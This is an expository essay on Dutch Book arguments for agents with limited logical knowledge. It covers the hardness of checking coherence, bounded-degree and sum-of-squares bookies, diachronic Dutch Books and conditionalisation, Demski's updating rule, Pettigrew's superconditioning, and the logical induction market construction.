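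If four exams all clash with each other, no timetable exists. The agent pays 4 for bets on all twelve sentences, but each of the three slots can hold only one of these exams, so at most three bets pay and the agent loses at least 1. With hundreds of exams and many clashes, no known method always determines quickly whether a timetable exists. Checking the pair axioms doesn't help, because the agent satisfies them by pricing the disjunction of each recorded pair at 2/3.

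An agent with this record can easily find some safe prices. For example, pricing every sentence at 0 is safe because S allows the world in which all of them are false. But the agent cannot easily check whether the prices it wants to post are safe.

A winning package is only a short list of stakes, but the bookie may have no short proof that it wins. If every exploitable list of prices had such a proof, every tautology would have a short proof that a computer could check quickly, which most complexity theorists doubt.

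Georgakopoulos and colleagues also show that a fast way to check packages would give a fast way to find them. Their algorithm proposes a set of stakes and looks for a world in which those stakes don't make a profit. If it finds one, it uses that world to narrow down the remaining candidates and tries again. With m prices, it needs about m² log m rounds. Some cases are easy, such as when each sentence connects at most two basic sentences and the connections form a tree, with no loops.

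Checking for a Dutch Book is still hard when bets pay only on proof. The safe prices are then belief functions instead of probabilities, and *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo, 1988) proves the same NP-completeness result for a logic of belief functions as for a logic of probabilities.

### Limiting the size of the bookie's steps

An agent that can't guard against every package might still guard against those that a bookie could recognise as profitable with limited effort. One can limit the bookie's running time, as Garrabrant and colleagues do, or restrict the proofs he can use to show that a package wins.

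Choose a whole number k. An agent's prices are *consistent up to size k* if, for every set of at most k sentences, we can put weights on the combinations of truth values of those sentences so that:

- the weights are at least 0 and sum to 1
- each sentence's price is the total weight of the combinations that make it true
- a combination has weight 0 if an entry in S about those sentences rules it out
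- any two sets give the same weights to combinations of the sentences they share.

(A and ¬A count as one sentence here, and their prices must sum to 1.)

This is a version of the Sherali–Adams hierarchy, a series of increasingly strict tests that computer scientists use to approximate a convex hull. The agent never has to write down a complete world. For 100 sentences and k = 3, there are 161,700 sets of three with eight combinations each, so the test is a linear programme with about 1.3 million weights. When k equals the number of sentences, the test is equivalent to the hull condition.

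The inverse theorem for this condition is:

**If prices are consistent up to size k, no package gives the bookie a profit of the form c + f₁ + … + f_m, where c is a positive constant, each f depends on at most k sentences, and no f is negative in any combination that the entries about its sentences leave open.**

The profit equation has to hold in every row of the truth table. The proof resembles the classical proof by expectation. Let E[f] be the weighted average of f, using the weights for the sentences that f depends on.

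1. Overlapping sets agree, so each product of up to k truth values has the same average whichever set we use. Every f is a combination of such products, so E[f + g] = E[f] + E[g] even if f and g depend on different sentences.
2. For each sentence A, the average of P(A) − V(A) is 0. The average of the bookie's whole profit is therefore 0, whatever the stakes.
3. Each E[f] is at least 0, because f is not negative in any combination with positive weight.
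4. If the profit were c + f₁ + … + f_m, its average would be at least c, which is positive. This contradicts step 2.

Conversely, by linear programming duality, if prices are not consistent up to size k, some package has a profit of this form. So the prices that are consistent up to size k are exactly those that are safe from a "size-k bookie", who uses a package only if he can split its profit in this way.

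For k = 2, this is an inverse argument built on pairs, like the one Demski wanted. Suppose S has at most one entry about any two sentences or their negations. The condition then requires only that prices lie between 0 and 1, that sentences S refutes have price 0 and sentences S proves have price 1, and that the prices of each contradictory pair sum to at most 1. An agent who satisfies the pair axioms and makes the prices of A and ¬A sum to 1 meets these requirements. So the pair axioms are almost sufficient against the size-2 bookie, though he is a weak opponent.

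Consider three sentences A, B and C, any two of which contradict each other, with a price of 0.5 each. For A and B, we can put a weight of 0.5 on "only A is true" and 0.5 on "only B is true", and do the same for the other pairs. These weights agree about each single sentence, so the prices are consistent up to size 2. But the bookie can sell all three bets for 1.5 and pay out at most 1. His profit is

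1.5 − V(A) − V(B) − V(C) = 0.5 + (1 − V(A) − V(B) − V(C)).

The part in brackets depends on three sentences and is never negative, since at most one of them is true, so a size-3 bookie can use the package. The problem also appears in the weights, because "only A", "only B" and "only C" would each need a weight of 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

Size 3 is also enough to find the Dutch Book in the ring of five sentences priced at 0.45 each. If R1 is true, its neighbours R2 and R5 are false, and at most one of R3 and R4 is true. If R1 is false, at most one of R2 and R3 is true, and at most one of R4 and R5. Either way, at most two of the five sentences are true. Each step involves only R1 and one contradictory pair. The same argument works for any ring with an odd number of sentences.

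The larger example from the previous section, with H at the hub of the ring, needs size 4. Its prices of 0.4 on R1 to R5 and 0.2 on H are consistent up to size 3, which we can check by giving every compatible pair in the ring a joint weight of 0.2. To expose the agent's loss of 0.4, the bookie must first consider whether H is true and then repeat the argument about R1.

Checking long lists of alternatives requires much larger sizes. If every two sentences on a list contradict each other, an agent can price each sentence at 1/k and still be consistent up to size k. For the ten possible values of a given digit of π, the size-2 bookie accepts a price of 0.5 on each value, and the size-3 bookie accepts 1/3. The limit on a common price doesn't fall to 0.1 until k = 10.

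### Sum-of-squares proofs

A bookie who can use squares needs much less effort for the digits. Write d₀ to d₉ for the truth values of D0 to D9. Each value is its own square, and the product of any two different ones is 0, so

(1 − d₀ − … − d₉)² = 1 − d₀ − … − d₉.

A square cannot be negative, so at most one of the sentences is true. If the bookie sells all ten bets at 0.5 each, the profit is 4 plus this square. The calculation involves all ten sentences but never multiplies more than two truth values.

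A *sum-of-squares proof* shows that a quantity is not negative by writing it as a sum of squares of polynomials, using any equations the variables satisfy. Its degree, the largest number of variables multiplied together, replaces k as the limit on the bookie. If no proof up to a given degree rules out the prices, they have a *pseudo-distribution* of that degree. This assigns an "average" to each product of truth values up to that degree, and the average of every permitted square is at least 0. *Sum-of-squares proofs and the quest toward optimal algorithms* (2014) presents the duality theorem behind this, which says that constraints have either a refutation of a given degree or a pseudo-distribution of that degree.

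A pseudo-distribution need not come from real probabilities on worlds. The three exclusive sentences priced at 0.5 are an example, if we use the size-2 test instead of squares. To match the prices and rule out every contradictory combination, we have to put a weight of 0.5 on each world with one true sentence and −0.5 on the world with none. But no question about only two of the sentences gets a negative value. For instance, "neither A nor B is true" gets 0.5 from the world where only the third sentence is true and −0.5 from the world where none is, which sum to 0.

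The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed that such objects describe the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power. In Windows on Theory's *A different type of pseudo* (2015), he considers a logical formula with only one satisfying assignment of truth values. Even a weak observer can deduce that a satisfying assignment must make every clause true, but it can't find that assignment. An ordinary probability distribution that makes every clause certain must put all its weight on the satisfying assignment. Barak therefore drops the requirement that weights on worlds be non-negative, and requires only that the averages agree with whatever the observer can deduce.

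*A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a hidden group in a network. Each pair of n points is joined with probability ½, and then ω of the points are chosen and all joined to each other, forming a *clique*. If ω is large enough, the network determines which points belong to the clique, so the probability that point 17 belongs, given the network, is 0 or 1. But finding the clique may take an observer too long, and Barak and colleagues interpret the observer's probability as the odds at which the observer would bet.

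Barak and colleagues want these odds to be *calibrated*, meaning that the average estimate across many such networks matches the true average. An observer who ignores the network and gives every point a probability of ω/n is already calibrated for single points. A better observer also counts connections, since members of the clique tend to have more of them. With a million points and a clique of 50, a point with 1,000 more connections than average has a probability of belonging to the clique about 10% higher than the starting estimate of 0.00005. Barak and colleagues require calibration for every quantity that a low-degree polynomial can express, which almost completely determines the pseudo-distribution.

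The result also covers random networks with no planted clique, where the largest clique has only about 2 log₂ n points. Yet for any fixed degree and large enough n, a pseudo-distribution usually exists for a clique of nearly √n points. The observer can bet consistently on which points belong to a clique that does not exist, and no low-degree sum-of-squares proof can show that it doesn't exist. In Windows on Theory's *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* (2016), Barak compares this to estimating the probability that a unicorn has blue eyes.

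Whether this is a convincing account of belief depends on how well sum-of-squares proofs capture what a limited reasoner can work out. Barak chose them partly because they match the best known algorithms for many problems. He hopes that in some settings they capture the abilities of every efficient observer, but they don't in general. One counterexample uses equations that each specify whether the number of true sentences among three is odd or even. A large random collection of these equations usually has no solution, but Barak and colleagues describe a pseudo-distribution, due to Dima Grigoriev, that treats them all as certain. Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding and subtracting equations, quickly reveals the contradiction. A bookie who uses this method can sell the agent a bet on every equation for 1 each, knowing that at least one will lose.

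Barak accepts that different rules of inference lead to different probabilities, and wrote in 2016 that a fuller theory was "still waiting to be discovered". Much of the later work uses pseudo-distributions as a technical tool. For example, *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses them to design and analyse algorithms, not to describe an observer's beliefs.

*Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality* (Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues, 2017) reaches the same mathematics by starting from bets. It considers an agent, Alice, who is offered bets whose payoffs are polynomials in unknown real numbers. Classical coherence requires her to accept every bet that can never lose, but recognising such bets is NP-hard in general. The paper only requires her to accept those whose payoff is a sum of squares of polynomials, which she can check efficiently. For instance, she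 must accept a payoff of ¼ − x(1 − x), because it equals (x − ½)², but she may decline x²y²(x² + y² − 1) + 1, which is never negative but is not a sum of squares.

They weaken the ban on sure losses in the same way. Alice is irrational only if she accepts a bet or combination of bets whose sure loss has a sum-of-squares proof. Their theory also includes the inverse result that a linear pricing rule satisfies this weaker ban if and only if it gives every sum of squares a price of at least 0. These pricing rules are pseudo-distributions.

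*Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics (Extended version)* (2019) derives quantum theory from this kind of coherence, and attributes its paradoxes to the fact that some payoffs that are never negative fail an efficient test. In *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019) use a different test to produce a form of entanglement with classical coins. The coin example suggests that such effects can come from the limit on computation alone, even if one doubts the application to physics.

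### How badly can a bookie exploit the agent?

An agent with limited time will probably post some exploitable prices, so it helps to measure how exploitable they are. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane developed such a measure, the rate of incoherence, in 1999. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), they suggest using it as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics, in answer to Savage's question about learning from mere thinking or computing.

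A rate compares the guaranteed loss with the size of the package. Several such rates are possible, and which agent is worse can depend on the one used.

| Prices | Largest sure loss if no stake exceeds 1 | Largest sure loss if the stakes sum to 1 | Largest sure loss as a share of the most the bets could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on A and 0.5 on ¬A | 0.1 | 0.05 | 9% |
| 0.45 on each sentence in the ring | 0.25 | 0.05 | 11% |
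| 0.5 on each of the ten digits | 4 | 0.4 | 80% |

The first column of losses shows the measure from the previous section, the smallest total price change, and the second shows the smallest possible value for the largest single change. The ring is worse than the pair by the first measure because it has more prices to correct, but the two are equal by the second because each price is wrong by the same amount.

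Calculating these rates exactly is at least as hard as probabilistic satisfiability, since a rate of 0 means the prices are safe. But the size-k test gives a lower bound, which is the largest loss the size-k bookie can guarantee. For the ten digits priced at 0.5, with no stake above 1, this bound is 0 for k = 2, about 1.67 for k = 3, 3 for k = 5, and the full 4 for k = 10.

Rates also let us compare two agents from the first section, now facing the omniscient bookie. The honest agent prices each digit at 0.1, while the guesser picks a digit on a whim and prices it at 1. If no stake can exceed 1, the honest agent's sure loss is 1.8. The guesser loses nothing if the guess is right and 2 if it is wrong. The guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so the guesser's average loss is also 1.8. If instead the sum of the *squared* stakes can be at most 1, the largest sure loss is the straight-line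 distance from the prices to the hull. This is about 0.95 for the honest agent and averages about 1.27 for the guesser, so the honest agent does better on average only under the second limit.

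## Changing prices as new contradictions are found

An agent can post safe prices every day and still be certain to lose money. Suppose it prices A at 0.6 on Monday and will price it at 0.5 on Tuesday, whatever it learns in between. Each price is safe on its own, but a bookie can sell the agent a bet on A on Monday and buy it back on Tuesday, which leaves the agent 0.1 worse off whether or not A is true. An agent in Demski's model changes its prices as its search adds to S, so an inverse argument has to cover both the prices at each moment and how the agent changes them.

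### Updating by conditional probability

Suppose a search for a proof of a conjecture A will run overnight, and let C be the sentence "the search finds a proof". On Monday the agent prices A at 0.6 and C at 0.2. It knows that A is true if the search finds a proof, so it also prices A ∧ C at 0.2, which leaves 0.4 for A ∧ ¬C. The *conditional probability* of A given C is

P(A | C) = P(A ∧ C)/P(C).

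The conditional probability of A is 0.2/0.2 = 1 given C and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 given ¬C. Conditionalisation makes these the agent's new prices for A, so the price should rise to 1 if the search succeeds and fall to 0.5 if it fails.

An agent might instead plan to keep its price for A at 0.6 after a failed search, because failing to find a contradiction doesn't prove anything. David Lewis devised a Dutch Book against such plans, and Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis. On Monday, the bookie buys a unit bet on A ∧ ¬C from the agent for 0.4 and sells the agent a bet that pays 0.6 if ¬C is true, for 0.48. If the search fails, he sells the agent a unit bet on A on Tuesday at the planned price of 0.6.

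| Outcome | Monday's payments | Bet on ¬C | Tuesday's bet on A | Bet on A ∧ ¬C | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof found | −0.08 | 0 | – | 0 | −0.08 |
| No proof, A true | −0.08 | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 | −1 | −0.08 |
| No proof, A false | −0.08 | 0.6 | 0 − 0.6 | 0 | −0.08 |

If the agent plans to price A at q after learning C, a bookie can take |P(A ∧ C) − qP(C)| from it. This amount is 0 only when q equals P(A | C).

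Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, explains that the argument assumes the agent has a settled plan for each possible result. It also assumes that the bookie knows on Monday whether the planned price is above or below the conditional probability, and that he and the agent both learn the true result on Tuesday. In the example above, the bookie also needs to know the planned price itself to choose the stake of 0.6. If the agent unexpectedly priced A at 0.4 after a failed search, it would finish 0.12 ahead.

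The package can also fail if the agent and the bookie both get the result wrong. Suppose the search has found a proof but a faulty display shows that it hasn't. The agent then buys the bet on A for 0.6, collects 1, owes nothing on A ∧ ¬C, and finishes 0.32 ahead. Rescorla repairs the argument by changing the second day's bet. The bookie always offers a bet on A at 0.6 that lapses unless ¬C is true, whatever he and the agent believe by then. An agent that is certain of C expects this bet to lapse and so doesn't object to it. The agent then loses 0.08 in every case, even when the display is wrong.

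The inverse half is due to Brian Skyrms (1987), who proved that **no bookie can inflict a sure loss on an agent whose prices satisfy the probability axioms and who updates by conditionalisation on what it learns.** With finitely many worlds, we can prove this by expectation:

1. Monday's prices come from a set of weights on the worlds, so the weighted average payoff of Monday's bets is 0.
2. After each result, the agent's new weights are the old ones for the worlds with that result, scaled up to sum to 1. Tuesday's bets have an average payoff of 0 under the new weights. The old weights for those worlds are the same numbers multiplied by a constant, so they also give 0.
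3. Adding Monday's bets to Tuesday's bets for every possible result gives an average total of 0 under the old weights. The total therefore can't be negative in every world.

The inverse argument holds even against a bookie who knows the agent's whole plan, whereas the ordinary argument needs one who knows at least part of it. But in the inverse argument, the bookie must not learn the result before the agent does, or he could win by betting on C.

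Here too the theorem depends on the class of bets. Skyrms proved it for bookies who bet on finitely many events on the second day, and Rescorla later extended it to all second-day strategies. The theorem also holds for agents who may learn something false, because it is harder to construct a package of bets that must win even when the learned result is wrong.

### Bets on the agent's future prices

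Bas van Fraassen used a similar package to defend Reflection, which requires today's probability of A, conditional on tomorrow's price for A being r, to equal r. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to "tomorrow I will price A at 0.9", and 0.3 to both that sentence and A being true. Its conditional probability for A is then 0.6 instead of 0.9, and Lewis's package costs it |0.3 − 0.9 × 0.5| = 0.15.

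But the agent may have a good reason for these prices, such as expecting misleading evidence. Most philosophers reject Reflection because of cases like this, and some are therefore suspicious of Lewis's argument too.

Rescorla's answer is that van Fraassen's bookie has to read tomorrow's price without error. If the agent does price A at 0.9 but the bookie misreads the price and offers no second bet, the agent can finish ahead. People can't read one another's degrees of belief infallibly, or even their own, so Rescorla concludes that violating Reflection doesn't guarantee a loss. (Rescorla rejects Mahtani's route to the same conclusion, on the grounds that people who make a bet have already fixed what its words mean.)

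This defence seems weaker for an agent in the forced betting setup, because its prices are public. If such an agent also learns its own prices, it cannot both violate Reflection and always update by conditionalisation. In the example, conditionalising on "I now price A at 0.9" would set the price to 0.6 and make that sentence false.

### Demski's rule for new search results

Demski applies Lewis's argument to the record S. He assumes that the agent can bet on what its theorem prover will find. If its language includes arithmetic, it contains a sentence C which says that con(Γ, n) = 1, meaning that a search of length n finds a contradiction in the set Γ. When this result enters S and produces a new record S*, the prices must change to

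P_{S*}(A) = P_S(A ∧ C)/P_S(C).

If the search finds nothing, ¬C replaces C. If several results arrive at once, the conjunction of the sentences describing them replaces C. (Demski's own formula for several results multiplies the conditional probability by the price of the conjunction. This looks like a slip, since it doesn't match his formula for one result and would push the price of a tautology below 1.)

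Under the updating rule, failed searches affect prices. The pair axioms do not use entries of the form con(Γ, n) = 0, so they would let the agent keep its price of 0.6 for the conjecture after a night without a proof, but the updating rule lowers it to 0.5.

Demski also wants today's price to equal the average of the prices the agent might post after the search, weighted by today's prices for the possible results. For the conjecture, this average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the average were higher than today's price, the agent would already expect its searches to make it more confident, so it would have reason to be more confident now.

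In classical probability this always holds, because A is true in exactly one of two ways, with C or with ¬C. An agent with limited logical knowledge may not have noticed that these two cases make up A. It could price A at 0.6 but A ∧ C at 0.2 and A ∧ ¬C at 0.3. Its price for A would then become 1 or 0.375, with a probability-weighted average of 0.5.

Demski's theorem therefore requires S to contain the relevant logical facts already. Let J be the sentence (A ∧ C) ∨ (A ∧ ¬C). For a search with two possible results, five entries are enough:

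- {A ∧ C, A ∧ ¬C} is contradictory, so the price of J is the sum of the prices of its two parts.
- {A, ¬J}, {¬(A ∨ ¬J)}, {J, ¬J} and {¬(J ∨ ¬J)} are contradictory, so A and J have the same price.

By the updating rule, the price of A ∧ C equals the price of C times the new price of A after a successful search. Likewise, the price of A ∧ ¬C equals the price of ¬C times the new price of A after a failed search. Adding the two products gives the theorem. With k possible results, the method needs k + 3 entries.

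### The bookie's extra powers and the existence question

Demski had asked for a bookie as ignorant of logic as the agent, but he admits that his argument for updating gives the bookie more power. The bookie observes the output of con and infers from it whether C is true, but Demski doesn't assume that the agent makes this inference. His only justification is that the argument requires this step and that agents can apparently still satisfy the resulting rule.

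One could remove the imbalance by letting the agent make the connection too, so that an entry in S settles the price of the sentence describing it. The agent and the bookie then learn the same thing at the same time, as Skyrms's theorem requires.

Even so, the updating rule can conflict with the pair axioms. Suppose the agent sees no link between the conjecture A and the sentence C about the search, and prices A at 0.6, C at 0.2 and A ∧ C at 0.12. If the search finds a contradiction in {¬A}, the updating rule gives A a price of 0.12/0.2 = 0.6, but the second pair axiom requires a price of 1. The agent avoids this conflict only if it gives A ∧ C and C the same price before the search. In general, it must already treat "the search finds a contradiction in Γ" as incompatible with every sentence in Γ being true.

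Demski leaves open when prices can satisfy both requirements, but we can construct such prices for a finite list of sentences and planned searches. We start with the rows of the truth table for the basic sentences, which include one sentence C for each search. We delete any row in which some C is true and every sentence in the set it describes is also true, then give each remaining row a positive weight. As results arrive, we delete the rows that conflict with them and scale up the weights of the others.

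The new prices are then conditional probabilities, and they lie in the convex hull because every surviving row respects every contradiction in S. If the background theory is consistent and includes arithmetic, at least one row always survives, because every search has its actual result in a model of the theory. This construction satisfies the pair axioms, so by Skyrms's theorem it protects the agent from a bookie who bets both before and after a search.

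Demski wanted prices for every sentence and for searches of any length, which no finite truth table can supply. He suggested combining a computable probability distribution over infinite sets of constraints, a model of how long the search takes to find each constraint, and a process that builds random theories consistent with the constraints. He tried to construct this but found it more complicated than he had hoped, and left it for another post.

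### Ruling out worlds without learning a sentence

Pettigrew distinguishes two ways of learning a logical fact. In the first, a person learns that a sentence they have already priced is true, and should conditionalise on it. In the second, they rule out some worlds directly, without having priced any sentence that expresses what they learned. For instance, the person who noticed that a third sentence was the disjunction of A and B had not priced any sentence about that relation.

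Conditionalisation doesn't cover the second case because there is no P(C) to divide by. Pettigrew replaces it with a rule called *superconditioning*, which requires that some weights on the worlds reproduce the old prices. The same weights, when restricted to the worlds left by each possible discovery and scaled up, must also reproduce the prices planned for that discovery. Pettigrew gives a theorem that a bookie has a Dutch Book against the old prices and the plan together if and only if no such weights exist.

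In Pettigrew's example, someone prices A at 1/4, B at 2/3 and A ∨ B at 3/4, and is about to find out whether A and B are both true. The three prices allow only one set of weights:

| True sentences | Weight before | Weight after learning that A and B are not both true |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/6 | 0 |
| A only | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| B only | 1/2 | 6/10 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 3/10 |

The new prices must therefore be 0.1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.7 for A ∨ B. If the person had never priced A ∨ B, the world where both sentences are true could have any weight from 0 to 1/4. The new price of A could then be anything from 0 to 1/4, so someone who prices fewer sentences has more freedom in how to update.

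Superconditioning also lets us drop the bets on C that gave Demski's bookie his extra powers. Suppose the agent prices the conjecture A at 0.6 but posts no price on C. It plans to raise A's price to 1 if the search finds a proof and set it to f otherwise. Suitable weights exist for any f from 0 to 0.6. If f is higher, say 0.7, the price rises either way. The bookie can buy the bet on A for 0.6 on Monday and sell it back on Tuesday for 1 or 0.7, so the agent loses 0.4 or 0.1. He doesn't have to settle a bet on C or understand what the search was for.

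A person sometimes needs prices on logical claims, though. Pettigrew considers Garber's example of a scientist who discovers that Einstein's field equations entail the known drift in Mercury's orbit. If the scientist prices only the equations and the drift, the discovery rules out the world where the equations are true and the drift is false. But the scientist was already certain of the drift, so that world had no weight, and ruling it out changes no prices. For the discovery to support the theory, the scientist must have priced the claim that one *entails* the other. But not every discovery can be about a priced sentence, because the person must first work out what a new sentence means, and that is itself a discovery of the second kind.

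Both rules say how prices should change from one day to the next, but leave the starting prices almost free. An agent could begin by pricing "the digit is 7" at 0.9 for every distant digit of π, treating the digits as independent. It could then conditionalise perfectly forever and still price "the next digit is 7" at 0.9. It would lose money on average, but no bookie could guarantee a profit using only what the agent had learned so far.

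### Logical induction: a market instead of a list of axioms

*Logical Induction* starts from the agent's opponents rather than from rules for the agent. It fixes a class of betting strategies, constructs prices that none of them can exploit, and then derives the properties those prices must have.

- A *deductive process* is a program that lists proved sentences, adding a finite number each day. On day n it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A world is allowed on day n if it makes all the sentences listed so far true and respects "and", "or" and "not".
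- A *market* is a program that posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day. These are the agent's prices.
- A *trader* is a sequence of strategies, one per day. Each strategy takes the prices up to and including that day and returns the number of unit bets to buy or sell on each sentence. These numbers must vary continuously with the prices. A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can write out the strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some power of n.

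On each day, the trader's bets so far have a total value in each world allowed on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day could be down up to 49.5 before then. From day 100, each of its shares is worth 1 in every allowed world, so it is 0.5 ahead on each one and its gains grow without limit.

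Unlike a Dutch Book, this kind of exploitation requires that the trader's winnings can grow without limit, so a single sure loss doesn't count, however large. The trader also needn't be certain to win. Suppose the price of A falls towards 0 although the theory never refutes A. A trader can buy a bet that pays 1 if A is true when the price falls below 0.5, another when it falls below 0.25, and so on. It never spends more than 1 in total, but if A is true, every bet pays 1. A logical inductor's price for a sentence therefore can't approach 0 unless the theory refutes the sentence. Strict coherence is a similar requirement for prices at a single moment.

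The definition also handles bets that nobody ever settles. Suppose the deductive process lists A ∨ B but never proves or refutes A or B. A trader who has bought ten unit bets on A at 0.2 and ten on B at 0.3 has spent 5, and the bets are worth at least 10 in every allowed world. Under Demski's rule that bets pay only on proof, the trader might never receive any money. *Logical Induction* still counts a gain of at least 5, because it values bets by what they are worth in the allowed worlds.

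### The trader who buys low and sells high

The paper's first theorem is that a logical inductor's price for any sentence must settle down to a limit. To see why, suppose the price of A falls below 0.4 infinitely often and rises above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader waits until the price is below 0.4, buys a unit bet, waits until the price is above 0.6, sells it, and starts again. Its first few trades might look like this:

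| Day | Price of A | Trade | Cash | Worth if A is true | Worth if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | Buy | −0.38 | 0.62 | −0.38 |
| 9 | 0.63 | Sell | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.35 | Buy | −0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 41 | 0.66 | Sell | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Each round earns the trader at least 0.2 whether or not A is true. The trader never holds more than one bet, which cost it less than 0.4, so its worth never falls below −0.4. Since its worth also grows without limit, it exploits the market. The same argument works for any gap between a low price and a high one, however narrow, so the price of A cannot swing forever.

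This strategy isn't quite legal, because it jumps from no trade to a full trade when the price crosses 0.4. A legal trader can instead increase its purchase gradually from nothing at 0.45 to a whole bet at 0.4. It can likewise increase its sale from nothing at 0.55 to a whole bet at 0.6. It still gains at least 0.1 per round.

This trader only needs to wait. Unlike Lewis's bookie, it doesn't need to know the agent's plan or when the price will next rise. It also doesn't rely on a fault in any single day's prices. The prices might satisfy all the probability axioms every day.

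### How unexploitable prices can exist

The paper's main theorem is that for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor. Constructing one seems circular, because the market must set prices that the traders can't beat, but the traders see those prices before they trade.

Let X be the sentence "the price of X today is below 0.5". If the price is below 0.5, X is true and buyers profit; otherwise X is false and sellers profit. A trader who buys below 0.5 and sells otherwise therefore profits at any price. But if the amount a trader buys or sells varies continuously with the price, a trader who buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 must trade nothing at some price in between, and the market can set that price.

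To price many sentences at once, the construction uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves some point fixed. Here each point in the cube is a list of prices, and the map raises each price by the amount the trader would buy and lowers it by the amount the trader would sell, stopping at 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the trader buys only bets priced at 1 and sells only bets priced at 0, so it can't gain in any world. A program can only approximate this point, but that is enough if the errors shrink fast. For instance, if the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ on day n, it can never gain more than 1 in total.

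The construction combines infinitely many traders into a single trader, adding more of them each day. It gives each one a budget that caps its losses, so that one trader's losses can't outweigh another's winnings. If any efficiently computable trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The market sets its prices to stop the combined trader, so no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

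The classical inverse theorem assumes the probability axioms and proves that any prices satisfying them are safe from Dutch Books. Here the prices are constructed to be safe, and the definition doesn't include the axioms. Ordinary Dutch Book arguments then show that the limiting prices satisfy them. For example, if the limiting prices violated additivity for two incompatible sentences A and B, a trader could wait until the prices had nearly settled and the deductive process had shown that A and B were incompatible. It could then make the standard set of bets on A, B and A ∨ B every day, for nearly the same profit each time.

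Safety implies coherence in the limit, but a market can be coherent in the limit without being safe. Suppose we change one of a logical inductor's prices each day, so that on day n the sentence "n + n is even" costs 0. Each sentence has the wrong price on only one day, so the limiting prices are unchanged and still coherent. But a trader can buy the mispriced bet for nothing every day and gain without limit. So the theorem doesn't give a list of axioms that would play the same role as Demski's three.

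### What a logical inductor learns before the limit

Many of the paper's results concern infinite sequences of sentences that a program can write down quickly, even if proving them takes far longer. If every sentence in such a sequence is a theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. The day-n price of the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" still approaches 1, perhaps long before the deductive process can run the program on that input. Otherwise a trader could keep buying the underpriced bets and profit when the proofs arrive.

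Market prices also come to reflect logical relations among any number of sentences. If a weighted sum of truth values stays within a bound in every consistent world, the same weighted sum of prices eventually stays approximately within that bound. For example, at most two of the five sentences in the ring about a digit of π can be true. If there is one such ring for each digit in an endless series, the total price of the nth ring on day n can't stay above 2 by any fixed margin. The hull condition limits the total to exactly 2 or less, but only once S contains the contradictions.

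Logical inductors also assign roughly the right prices to sentences about the digits of π, for the reason Savage's bettor would give. If no efficient method predicts a series of distant digits, the price of "the nth of these digits is 7" on day n approaches 0.1 as n grows. An agent who priced every such sentence at 0.9 would satisfy the hull condition as long as the digits remained unknown, but a trader could exploit the agent by repeatedly selling at that price.

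Demski's theorem on expected future prices also has a counterpart. For any sequence of sentences that can be generated quickly, the price on day n approaches the market's expectation that day of the price on a chosen later day. This result requires no list of recorded contradictions, but it holds only approximately and only for large n.

The exact form of Reflection fails, as it should. Let Y be the sentence "my price for Y next week will be below 0.5". Given that next week's price will be exactly 0.5, Y is false, so its conditional probability should be 0, not the 0.5 that Reflection requires. *Logical Induction* proves an approximate version. If the condition is only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, a logical inductor's present conditional price for Y is about 0.5.

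### Losses that logical induction permits

None of these results protects the agent from exploitation on a particular day. The paper proves that a logical inductor remains one no matter how we change its prices on a finite number of days. For example, it could price every sentence at 0 on day 23, and a bookie could then buy a bet on "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing.

Milder faults can occur without anyone tampering with the prices. The paper gives the example of a market whose prices on day 17 do not yet reflect that A ∧ B implies B. It prices B at 0.01 but A ∧ B at 0.12, which offers a bookie a sure gain of at least 0.11.

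The market the paper constructs is open to a Dutch Book every day. It gives non-zero prices to only finitely many sentences at a time, so a bookie can buy bets on infinitely many tautologies for nothing. No efficiently computable trader can profit from this forever, because the market keeps adding sentences to its list and eventually gives non-zero prices to the tautologies that trader can find. But a full-record bookie can still exploit the agent on a single day.

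The criterion doesn't specify when the agent will stop making a given kind of mistake. If a price approaches 1 "by day n", then for any margin of error there is some day after which the price stays within it, but that day may be extremely late. The paper acknowledges poor convergence bounds. The criterion also sets no common limit on how much traders may win, and only requires that each trader's possible winnings have some limit if its losses do.

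*Logical Induction* lists other drawbacks of its algorithm, which uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on, so its creators call it "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty. They limited traders to polynomial time partly for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit would give a market that runs faster but detects fewer patterns.

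One might want a reasoner that checks case after case of a true generalisation to approach certainty that it holds in every case. No computable method with coherent limiting prices can always do this, so logical inductors can't either.

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the way a logical inductor updates its prices is "not very transparent", and that a more principled account of the individual steps might be possible. Conditionalising every day's prices on a new axiom turns a logical inductor into one for the enlarged theory. But the logical induction criterion doesn't require prices to change by conditionalisation from one day to the next as proofs arrive, so Lewis's bookie, who bets on Monday and again on Tuesday, may still have a Dutch Book against the inductor.
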